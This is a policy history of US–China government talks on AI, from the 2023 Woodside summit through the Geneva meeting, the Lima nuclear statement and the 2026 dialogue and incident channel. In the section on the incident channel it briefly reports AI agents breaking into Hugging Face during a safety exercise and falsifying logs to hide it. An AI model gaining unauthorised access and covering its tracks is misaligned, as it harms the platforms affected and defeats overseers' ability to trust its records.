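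Sheehan's argument is persuasive for commercial AI. It is weaker for military AI, because the regulations he had in mind apply mostly to companies.

He also warned Washington to find out which Chinese agency it would be talking to. The Cyberspace Administration of China had written most of the country's AI regulations and led the drafting of Xi's governance initiative, while the science ministry had led the delegation to Bletchley Park. The two had different expertise and concerns, and China's leaders had sent mixed signals about which would represent the country abroad.

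Analysts at Brookings wrote that nobody had said what the talks were about. In conversations between Americans and Chinese, "AI" could mean self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, facial recognition, ChatGPT or "a potential robot apocalypse". The two countries did not agree on which problem to solve, and neither did the agencies within each government. Without a narrower agenda, the analysts feared, the talks would become a "ritual airing of grievances". China would complain about chips and the United States about Chinese use of AI for surveillance, and either complaint could halt the discussion.

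The vagueness may have made the agreement possible. If the American side had insisted on putting nuclear weapons at the top of the agenda, or the Chinese side had insisted on export controls, there might have been no talks to announce. Leaders often leave such details to officials, but here that only postponed the argument over the agenda and left it to people with less authority to compromise.

Brookings suggested filling the gap with work on sharing data, in addition to its proposals on nuclear launch decisions and the labelling of AI-generated material. The two countries could learn more about climate change or disease by combining their data, but each feared giving away sensitive information, such as human genomes. Some techniques let a developer train a model on personal data without seeing it, and experts from both sides could write standards for using them. This proposal was the closest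 to what the Chinese readout calls cooperation, and it had little to do with the risks mentioned in the American readout.

Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, was more doubtful. In its *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*, he annotated the White House's sentence on AI with "I'm pretty pessimistic but who knows". He thought Xi had no interest in substantive cooperation on big issues, so switching working groups on and off would not achieve much. He cited an earlier interview with Michèle Flournoy, who had dealt with the Chinese military as a Pentagon official under Obama. She recalled that the Chinese side asked for something in return whenever the Americans proposed ways to reduce risk, and that it also argued safety measures would encourage the United States to behave more recklessly.

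Flournoy was describing hotlines and encounters between ships and aircraft, where China may gain from keeping American forces nervous. China has less to gain from a terrorist with a dangerous AI model or an accident in its own systems. Her account is more useful for predicting how talks on military AI might go, where the argument that safety measures invite recklessness would apply almost unchanged.

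Schneider also reprinted an assessment by Manoj Kewalramani, who writes a daily review of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Kewalramani considered the meeting productive but did not expect it to change the direction of the relationship. He listed Biden's tangible gains as military dialogue, climate and counternarcotics, leaving out AI. Yukon Huang of Carnegie also left AI out of a similar list.

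Republicans in Congress dismissed the summit as a whole. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it "yet another fruitless meeting", and his committee complained in a press release of "a mere promise of more meetings in the future" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on President Biden's Disappointing Meeting with Chairman Xi* (2023)). Mike Gallagher, who led the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told the Washington Examiner that he had seen only "promises of future talks and potentially new pandas".

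This describes the AI agreement accurately but is less fair to the fentanyl arrangement, under which China had promised to act. McCaul also objected that the administration held such meetings without getting anything in return, but on AI it had given nothing away, unless the meeting with Xi itself counts as a concession. Gallagher seems to have thought it did, since he complained that the United States had spent a year of foreign policy pursuing the meeting.

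Burack (2023), in *Less Than Nothing to Show for Failed Biden-Xi Summit*, went further and argued that poor communication had not caused the tensions between the two countries. American officials would have agreed that talking could not settle the dispute over Taiwan or the competition in technology, but their claim was narrower. Biden told reporters that cutting off military contact is "how accidents happen", and the case for AI talks rests on the same idea, that two governments with incompatible goals can still misread each other's AI systems.

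Others doubted that China would honour any agreement. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, accused the Chinese government of lying and wanted Biden to warn Xi against using AI to interfere in the 2024 American elections, according to The Washington Times. A promise to hold talks gave China very little to violate, and American officials could deliver such a warning at the talks. The objection would be stronger against a later agreement that set real limits. The same week, the State Department's cyberspace ambassador, Nathaniel Fick, told lawmakers it would be harder to stop adversaries from using AI than to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

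The Chinese press gave the AI talks more prominence than American critics did. Xinhua published a separate item on them. China Daily's *Xi, Biden tackle pressing issues* (Xu, 2023) listed the talks first among the pledges, ahead of counternarcotics and climate. The Global Times put AI before military communication in the headline of *China-US San Francisco summit concludes, agreeing on enhancing cooperation on AI* (2023).

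These outlets belong to the state or the party and were following the order of the official readout, so AI's prominence reflects what the Chinese government wanted readers to notice. The government had reason to lead with AI. Washington had pressed for military contacts for more than a year, so resuming them could look like giving in, whereas a dialogue on a new technology showed China and the United States starting something together as equals.

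## From the summit to the first meeting in Geneva

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, almost six months after the Woodside summit. They had moved faster on the other two results Biden announced. The countries' top generals spoke by video on 21 December. Defence officials met at the Pentagon on 9 January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). A new counternarcotics working group met in Beijing on 30 January.

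Neither government seems to have explained publicly why AI took longer. The most likely reason is that AI, unlike the other two subjects, had no earlier channel to revive. The US also consulted allies "quite extensively" before the meeting, according to an American official quoted in Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*.

### Bangkok, January 2024

Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi discussed the AI talks again in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024, when they met for more than 12 hours. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024), an unnamed official said both sides had "reiterated their interest" in discussing the risks of advanced AI. The official expected the dialogue to take place in the spring but had no date. Bangkok Post's *China and US hold fruitful talks in Bangkok* also reported an agreement to set up an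 intergovernmental dialogue in the spring.

Sullivan gave his own account three days later at the Council on Foreign Relations in Washington. When Stephen Hadley, a former national security advisor, asked what the Bangkok meeting had produced, Sullivan mentioned AI first. He said in the Council's *The Future of U.S.-China Relations* that he and Wang had managed to "fix the launch of this AI dialogue" and had discussed what its elements would be, but he did not list them.

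Sullivan was clearer about why Washington wanted a narrow agenda. When Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy pointed out that AI could support either open or closed forms of government, Sullivan replied that the United States had a very different vision of AI governance from China's, and that the dialogue would therefore concentrate on the two countries' responsibility to manage risks. By his account, the administration limited the talks to risk because it expected to agree with China on little else.

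Sullivan also told the audience that the administration was "definitely not interested in dialogue just for dialogue's sake". He said it wanted a small number of working-level consultations that achieved results, with counternarcotics as the model. The Geneva meeting did not fit that description well, since American officials said beforehand that they were not seeking a particular result.

Sullivan and Wang had also discussed the boundary between economics and national security in Bangkok, but did not fully agree on where it lay. The unnamed official said both sides welcomed further communication about technology restrictions "in economic channels", such as Treasury Secretary Yellen's and Commerce Secretary Raimondo's contacts with their counterparts. American officials evidently hoped to hear Chinese complaints about chips in those channels and keep the AI dialogue for safety.

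But Sullivan gave China a new reason to complain that same evening by saying the world could expect more updates to the export controls, because "as the technology evolves our controls have to evolve". The South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues* reported that he hinted the next updates could come in the autumn.

### The April call and Blinken's visit to Beijing

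Sullivan and Wang had agreed in Bangkok to arrange a phone call between their presidents "sooner rather than later". Biden and Xi spoke on 2 April, more than nine weeks later, in their first conversation since Woodside. They touched on AI, and the formal talks were due in the coming weeks, according to *Biden and Xi discuss Taiwan, AI and fentanyl*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

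Xi complained that Washington had taken further measures against China's economy, trade and technology in recent months, Chinese state television reported. He said the growing list of sanctioned Chinese companies was "not derisking but creating risks". De-risking was the Biden administration's term for reducing dependence on China and keeping sensitive technology from it without cutting economic ties. Biden answered that he would keep limiting the transfer of some advanced technology.

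The two countries found it easier to agree on AI at the United Nations. About two weeks before the call, both had joined more than 120 other countries in backing a General Assembly resolution on safeguards for AI. An American official later said that US diplomats had "negotiated very hard" with the Chinese over the text.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken then discussed AI with Wang in Beijing in April, and they agreed to hold the first formal talks, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). The presidents had already promised talks in November, and Sullivan and Wang had settled on the spring in January, so Blinken and Wang probably added only a time and place. The meeting took place within the period that American officials had given in January, so most of the delay was planned.

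### What Washington would not negotiate

American officials briefed reporters anonymously on Friday 10 May, four days before the meeting. They ruled out several things:

- a joint statement or any other particular deliverable;
- technical collaboration with China, including joint research on frontier AI;
- negotiation over American "technology protection policies", which include the export controls on chips.

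One official said the talks would focus on "risk and safety", especially for advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The two sides would explain how they dealt with those risks at home and discuss AI safety principles and the role of international governance. The Americans planned to describe their voluntary commitments with leading AI companies and their requirements for safety tests, according to an Associated Press preview in SecurityWeek, *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*.

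The Chinese government announced a similar agenda. Xinhua, citing the foreign ministry, said the two sides would discuss the technological risks of AI and global governance.

Officials gave reporters few specifics about what the talks would cover. Asked about AI in the control of nuclear weapons, one would say only that they expected "a discussion of the full range of risks", although the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use such weapons. Election interference was not on the agenda, but another official said it could come up, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). On the theft of American AI technology, an official said only that each side would raise its concerns.

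To justify the meeting, one official said that the United States was competing with China to "shape the rules of the road" for AI but also wanted to explore whether all countries could accept some of those rules. The officials contrasted the dialogue with Washington's much closer work with friendly governments.

The exclusions protected the administration from the charge that it was trading away American technology. They also removed from negotiation the one subject on which China wanted the United States to change its policy. Chinese diplomats could still object to the chip controls in Geneva, but they could not expect the United States to loosen them in exchange for a concession on AI safety.

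### Who went to Geneva

The delegations, each with roughly nine officials, met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, according to a Bloomberg story in The Japan Times (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, names the co-chairs. Both governments listed the bodies that took part.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, director-general of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
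| Bodies taking part | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign ministry, science ministry, industry and information technology ministry, National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning), Cyberspace Administration (internet regulation), Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office |

Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the people who would have to change military procedures to prevent accidents with military AI do not seem to have been there. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the meeting "focused on AI military applications". The lists make that doubtful, and neither government mentioned weapons in its public account.

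The subject probably came up. Nextgov reported beforehand that the delegates would discuss military and national security uses of AI, and Bloomberg reported that officials from both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from triggering a nuclear war. Chinese delegates could share that goal without accepting the American rule on human control of nuclear weapons. According to Chhabra, China still did not accept the rule a month later.

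Neither government put its arms control officials in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing gave the talks to the department that handles relations with the United States, although its foreign ministry has a Department of Arms Control. This suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of the bilateral relationship. Yang's job covered every dispute between the two countries, so he had good reason to bring up the chip controls whatever the official topic was.

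Analysts disagree about how much technical knowledge the delegations had. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe a mismatch, which they blame for turning the discussion towards politics and trade. But the Asia Society analysis describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking" in Geneva and the American delegates as generalists from the White House and the diplomatic service.

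The difference is partly about what counts as an expert. Unlike Yang, Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy full time. Karman Lucero, writing for Project Syndicate, took their selection as a sign that Washington wanted to discuss concrete risks it could manage or regulate itself. But a White House official who knows technology policy well may never have tested a large AI model, and the Asia Society analysis is about people who do that work.

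Singer's description fits the diplomat who led the Chinese delegation in Geneva better than it fits the other delegates. Beijing also sent officials from four bodies with domestic responsibilities for technology or industry, including the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry, the two agencies that Matt Sheehan had thought might speak for China.

Breaking Defense called Chhabra and Center "mid-tier officials". They and Yang could explain their governments' policies, but officials at that level could hardly have changed American export controls or Chinese nuclear policy during the meeting.

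### The two governments' public accounts

Washington and Beijing published separate accounts the day after the meeting. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". Diplomats often use "candid" to describe meetings where they disagreed. The Chinese foreign ministry described the talks as "in-depth, professional and constructive", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

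The Americans told the Chinese that AI should help both developed and developing countries, and that it had to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to do so. They also "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Watson did not describe the misuse or name anyone else responsible for it, the Associated Press noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, published by PBS. The article mentioned Chinese surveillance and the fear of political deepfakes as background, but Watson did not confirm either.

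The Chinese delegates said AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair. They wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, which the Associated Press noted could sideline the United States. They also complained about American "restrictions and pressure" on China's AI sector, in the Associated Press's translation. The Chinese government's English version has "restrictions and repression".

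In their published statements, the White House complained about misuse and the Chinese foreign ministry about export controls, and neither mentioned the other's complaint. The statements do not contradict each other, but someone who read only one would think that only one side had complained.

The Chinese text contains one sign of movement towards the American agenda. After Woodside, the Chinese foreign ministry had reported the agreement on AI talks without mentioning risk. This time it listed AI's risks first among the subjects discussed and said both sides recognised that the technology brought risks as well as opportunities. The concession was very general, and China had accepted similar language at Bletchley Park, but Beijing was now using it to describe the bilateral dialogue.

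The Chinese text is also the only one that records anything like a joint conclusion, with both sides reaffirming that they will carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco. In Watson's statement, only the United States affirms the need to keep lines of communication open.

### What participants said later

Two years later, four attendees described the meeting more bluntly to The Times. They said the American delegation had arrived with high hopes that were "abruptly dashed". The Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

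The high hopes are hard to reconcile with the 10 May briefing, where officials promised almost nothing. The delegation may have been more ambitious in private, or the disappointment may have grown in memory after the talks lapsed. The newspaper does not name the four or give their nationalities, but it tells the story from the American side. Seth Center, who led the delegation with Chhabra, has said much the same under his own name.

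The attendees' claim about export controls is the best supported, because the Chinese foreign ministry published an objection to American restrictions the day after the meeting. Singer writes that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" trade, in which it would have relaxed controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. He was not a participant, and he does not say who proposed the trade or whether anyone discussed it in Geneva.

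It is harder to know why the Chinese treated runaway AI as theoretical. Sullivan thinks they were sincere, but Daniel Remler, who was in Geneva, doubts that they were as ignorant of the risks as they claimed. He told The Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that leaders of China's top laboratories complain openly about their lack of computing power. In his view, China had not chosen to fall behind in the AI race.

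If Remler is right, the delegates in Geneva may have understood the American concern and played it down to gain an advantage. But his evidence is about engineers and company leaders in 2026. The officials Yang brought to Geneva may have known much less about the technology, and in 2024 they had less reason to take the danger seriously.

Sullivan judged the meeting more kindly in January 2026. He wrote that it "didn't produce any significant results", but that the two sides identified critical areas of risk needing more work, and that meeting at all was an important step. He did not name the areas. Neither government listed him among the participants, so he was probably relying on what his staff told him. He was also arguing for new talks when he wrote this.

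His account and that of the four attendees can both be true. Chinese officials could have dismissed the idea of AI escaping human control and still agreed that other dangers deserved attention. Bloomberg's report of a shared wish to avoid an accidental nuclear war supports this possibility, and it appeared within ten days of the meeting, before anyone knew that the talks would lapse.

No Chinese delegate appears to have published an account of the meeting. The nearest substitute is *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), in which Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS calls Geneva "a cautious but meaningful step" and writes that it made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments. Calling AI a standing item was generous in May 2026, when the governments had not held another session for two years.

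In all these accounts, the two sides discussed risk, and none reports that they reached an agreement. The main dispute is whether the Chinese delegates engaged with the dangers the Americans had come to discuss. The people known to have attended say the Chinese delegates did not engage with the danger of runaway AI.

### The second session that never met

The day after the meeting, Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued. Geopolitechs described a second session as likely because both governments had written positively about further communication.

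Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. The Chinese press release said they had agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue, among other things, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The release gave no date for the second round.

The second round never took place. The May 2026 newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from AI Safety in China, described a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety") (Xiao, 2026) also dates the last official dialogue to May 2024.

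Neither government is known to have cancelled the session or explained why it did not take place. The US presidential election partly explains it. The vote was ten weeks after the Beijing meeting and Biden was not running, so Chinese officials had little reason to prepare a difficult discussion with people who would leave office in January. The American side was also trying to finish the nuclear statement for the presidents' last meeting, in Lima, and may have put its effort into that instead.

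The Asia Society analysis argues that the channel, along with Center's post at the State Department, did not survive the change of administration mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran the talks, and no institution with technical expertise and authority over advanced models had a stake in them. This helps explain why nobody kept the talks going in 2025, but not why the two governments failed to meet between August and January, when most of the officials who had arranged the first session were presumably still in their jobs.

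The Geneva meeting was still the only session when the Chinese government announced on 19 May 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

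## From the Lima statement to the talks of 2026

The second round of AI talks never took place, but in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific commitment to come out of their contacts on AI. The dialogue then lapsed under Donald Trump, who revived it in 2026 with different officials in charge.

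### From Beijing to Lima

An unnamed official said on a press call published by the White House (2024) that preparations for the Lima meeting began with Sullivan's visit to Beijing in late August 2024. The official said the Americans had worked on military contacts, counternarcotics and AI at Woodside, and then reviewed each subject. On AI, according to the official, the two sides had begun "difficult but productive conversations" about safety and risk.

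The official also said these conversations had helped make possible two resolutions at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one that summer. The Geneva meeting took place two months after the first resolution, so it could not have contributed to that one, but it may have helped with the second.

AI already seemed to matter less than the other two subjects. When a reporter asked what Biden wanted to bring home from Lima, the official said there was no long list of deliverables and singled out the law enforcement and military channels as the ones to keep working. Nobody on the call mentioned a statement on nuclear weapons. The officials may have been saving it for the president to announce. Their colleagues may have done the same before Woodside, when they called AI only a "possible" topic.

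The White House readout of the Lima meeting has three sentences on AI. In the first, the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve safety and international cooperation, and "promote AI for the good of all". The second is the nuclear commitment. In the third, they stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account contains the same nuclear commitment.

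The first sentence adds international cooperation and the good of all to the Woodside wording, but it shortens "advanced AI systems" to "AI systems" and omits "through U.S.-China government talks". The two presidents went further on substance than at Woodside, but the readout praises only the dialogue that had taken place and no longer promises further talks. It ends with a call for continued use of diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial and financial channels, without including AI.

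The word "responsible" appears in the third sentence as something both leaders stressed. This is slightly surprising, because Tong Zhao had said a year earlier that Chinese diplomats often objected to the word in texts on military AI.

### When the nuclear negotiation began

Lima came one year and one day after Woodside, so small differences in how long Sullivan said the nuclear negotiation took affect whether it began before, at or after the Woodside summit. In his January 2026 article he wrote "more than a year", which means that it had almost certainly begun by the time Biden and Xi met at Filoli, and earlier still if officials settled the text before the leaders met in Lima. He told PBS "nearly a year", which means that it began after Woodside, perhaps in December 2023 or at his meeting with Wang Yi in Bangkok in January 2024. His remark to The Wire China puts the start at the summit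 itself.

Other evidence suggests the Americans had the idea before Woodside but had not yet started negotiating a text. Sullivan had publicly suggested human control of nuclear weapons in June 2023, and arms control officials from both countries met nine days before the summit. On the day of the summit, an American official told reporters that AI was "not yet ready for a declaration". Sullivan could fairly have said "more than a year" if he was counting from the first approach to China, or "nearly a year" if he was counting from the first draft. He may also have been speaking loosely, since he misdated the Geneva meeting in the same PBS interview.

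In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra said that China still did not accept the American position, so it must have done so in the following five months. Sullivan visited in August, but no public account of the visit shows that he settled the matter there.

### China, Russia and the bomb

Sullivan said China hesitated partly because agreeing with Washington would expose a difference with Russia. But on the press call before Lima, the American official credited Beijing with speaking publicly, at the start of the war in Ukraine, against the use of tactical nuclear weapons. China had therefore already distanced itself somewhat from Russia on nuclear weapons before it affirmed human control over nuclear decisions. The official also said that trade figures showed no reduction in the Chinese exports that worried Washington, so China had not distanced itself from Russia's war more generally.

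No Chinese official appears to have explained publicly why Beijing accepted the statement in November. One likely reason is that it did not limit the size of China's arsenal, open it to inspection or affect China's access to chips. Both governments also expected Lima to be the presidents' last meeting, which gave their officials a deadline that the AI dialogue did not have.

Another of Sullivan's 2023 proposals had made some progress by then. The official said that in 2024 both countries had, for the first time, notified each other before launching intercontinental ballistic missiles, but did not mention a standing agreement to do so. Mallory Stewart had raised such notifications with her Chinese counterpart shortly before Woodside.

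### What the Lima statement leaves out

The Lima statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". American policy also requires humans to be involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out that decision. The difference matters most for warning systems. If Chinese leaders ordered a strike because of a false alarm from an AI system, as Gregory Allen feared, humans would still have made the decision, so the strike would be consistent with the statement.

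It also does not define human control. An officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is in control in one sense, but may have no practical way to question it. The American glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published the same year, set a stricter standard, which neither president adopted.

The Lima statement covers conventional weapons only in its sentence about prudence and responsibility, which would allow either military to deploy almost anything. The statement is not a treaty, and neither government announced a way to check whether the other was keeping to it. Checking would be difficult because an outside inspector would have to examine the software and procedures of a nuclear command system.

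Even so, after Lima, American diplomats could cite a sentence on AI and nuclear weapons that Xi had endorsed, which they could not do after Woodside. A later administration could try to extend it.

### The lapse of 2025

Sullivan told The Times that during the transition he urged Trump's team to "really pick up that dialogue". He said the new administration's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that its officials "didn't seem particularly interested".

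This is one side's account, by a former official who helped create the dialogue, of the administration that replaced his own. But it fits what Trump has said since. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him in November 2026 calling the technology "almost completely good" and opposing any "globalist regulation" of it. An administration with that view had little reason to revive a channel its predecessor had limited to discussing risk.

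Relations were also bad. The two governments spent much of 2025 in a tit-for-tat trade war, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* calls it, and tariffs occupied the officials who dealt with China.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the Chinese government, Xi named AI as one of several fields in which the two countries could cooperate, as he had at Woodside. The meeting did not restart the government talks on AI, though unofficial exchanges such as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the reported talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

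### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled a powerful new model, Claude Mythos Preview. "That's all changed in the past few weeks", Sullivan said of the administration's earlier indifference. The Times reported that the model alarmed officials in Beijing and Washington and prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to China in May.

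A senior official told reporters on the Sunday before the visit that the White House wanted a channel of communication for AI like those it had in many other areas. In 2023 American officials had asked for talks about risks that most of them expected later. This time they were reacting to a particular model, and they wanted a way to reach the Chinese government quickly as well as a forum for discussion.

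The reporting does not make clear what Chinese officials feared about Mythos. American officials were probably worried mainly about cyberattacks. A June 2026 executive order began to set up a classified process for evaluating AI models that focuses on cybersecurity, according to the Asia Society analysis.

Trump's visit to China was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented it mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. The two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Xi accepted an invitation to Washington in the autumn. The Chinese government announced the agreement to launch a government dialogue on AI.

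As at Woodside, the presidents approved talks and left their officials to work out what to discuss. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would lead the dialogue for the United States, had no connection with the Geneva meeting. Quartz (2026) reported his role in July, citing a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources.

Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American interest in talks. Sullivan thought that in 2023 Chinese officials had seen American safety proposals as a trap set by the country in the lead. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators now said instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. They also expected more American controls, which they thought would only push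 Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

### The September talks

Officials prepared the new dialogue with little publicity. On 7 September the Chinese government said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to the state news site China.com.cn (2026). Nine days later Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing the "shared risks" of AI with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

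Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in the United States that weekend, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese side described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which is close to how the foreign ministry had described Geneva.

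On 24 September, the day Xi was due in Washington, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce called the weekend's exchange the two sides' "first dialogue on AI", held under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). He may have meant the first under that mechanism, or the first of any kind, in which case he was not counting the Geneva meeting.

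The main differences between the two sets of talks are these:

| | Geneva, May 2024 | United States, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American leader | A White House technology director and a State Department envoy | The Treasury Secretary |
| Chinese leader | The head of a foreign ministry department | A vice premier |
| Setting | A separate meeting about AI | Part of a round of trade talks |
| Date for the next meeting | None | November 2026 |
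| Emergency channel | None announced | Agreed in principle |

The new leaders, Bessent and He Lifeng, had far more authority than the mid-level officials who met in Geneva, because both report to their presidents and already negotiate for them. He Lifeng also provided some continuity, since he had met Bessent's predecessor, Janet Yellen, five days before the 2023 Woodside summit.

After the Bangkok meeting in January 2024, Biden's officials wanted to hear complaints about technology restrictions in economic channels and keep the AI dialogue for safety. The trade setting of the 2026 talks reversed that choice by putting both subjects under the same two negotiators. This could make an agreement easier, because each side has something to offer the other. It could also turn safety measures into bargaining chips, so that a quarrel over tariffs would stop work on AI incidents.

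China's foreign ministry, which had led the delegation to Geneva, was no longer clearly in charge. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

### Two names for one dialogue

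After Trump and Xi met at the White House, each government published a short text on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts.

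"Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. Trump uses the phrase for AI in general because he dislikes the word "artificial". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, so if Xi did agree, his government still kept its own term.

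The two versions are almost identical apart from the name. Both say that the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the two countries will set up a channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

At Woodside the two governments had described the purpose of the talks differently, with the Americans writing about risk and the Chinese about cooperation. The phrase "risks and benefits" covers both subjects in a text that both governments can quote. But it drops the restriction to risk that Sullivan had wanted, so a Chinese official who raises access to technology can now say that he is discussing benefits.

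Some of China's position had not changed since Geneva. According to Xinhua's Japanese service, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to keep communicating with the United States through the dialogue, but he put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. He called the bilateral talks an "important pathway" for developing AI for everyone's benefit, as translated in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

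### How an incident channel might work

The channel for AI incidents is the part of the September agreement that had no counterpart at Woodside. Neither government has published rules for it. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described what it would need.

Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In July, for example, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs.

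Triolo said that before such a channel could operate, each government would have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would need technical staff to handle the messages.

The first step may be the hardest for the United States. The Asia Society analysis lists nine American bodies with some role in governing advanced AI, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for diplomacy with China on AI risk. The evaluation process begun under the June executive order is voluntary, and the government cannot warn China about an accident that a company has not reported to it. In China, responsibility is similarly divided among ministries.

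Opinions differ on what the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command and control. Deliberate attacks would be much harder to include, because the attacker would have little reason to report what it had done, and a government that suspected the other of an attack would have little reason to trust its explanation.

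Triolo also said the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A useful warning about a model's behaviour might reveal the model's capabilities, which both governments treat as a national advantage.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. He said cooperation was difficult because China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up. He still saw some value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

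### Shenzhen and the November session

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The talks were meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

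Most of this agenda dates from the Biden years. The White House's sentence on AI at Woodside was about "advanced" models, and the Americans had gone to Geneva to explain their safety tests. Sarah Beran, who had sat in the room with Biden and Xi at Woodside, was also part of the evening's programme. According to Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, she was taking over as president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the private group that hosted the speech.

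On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The Biden administration had also tightened chip controls a month before Woodside, and both summits went ahead.

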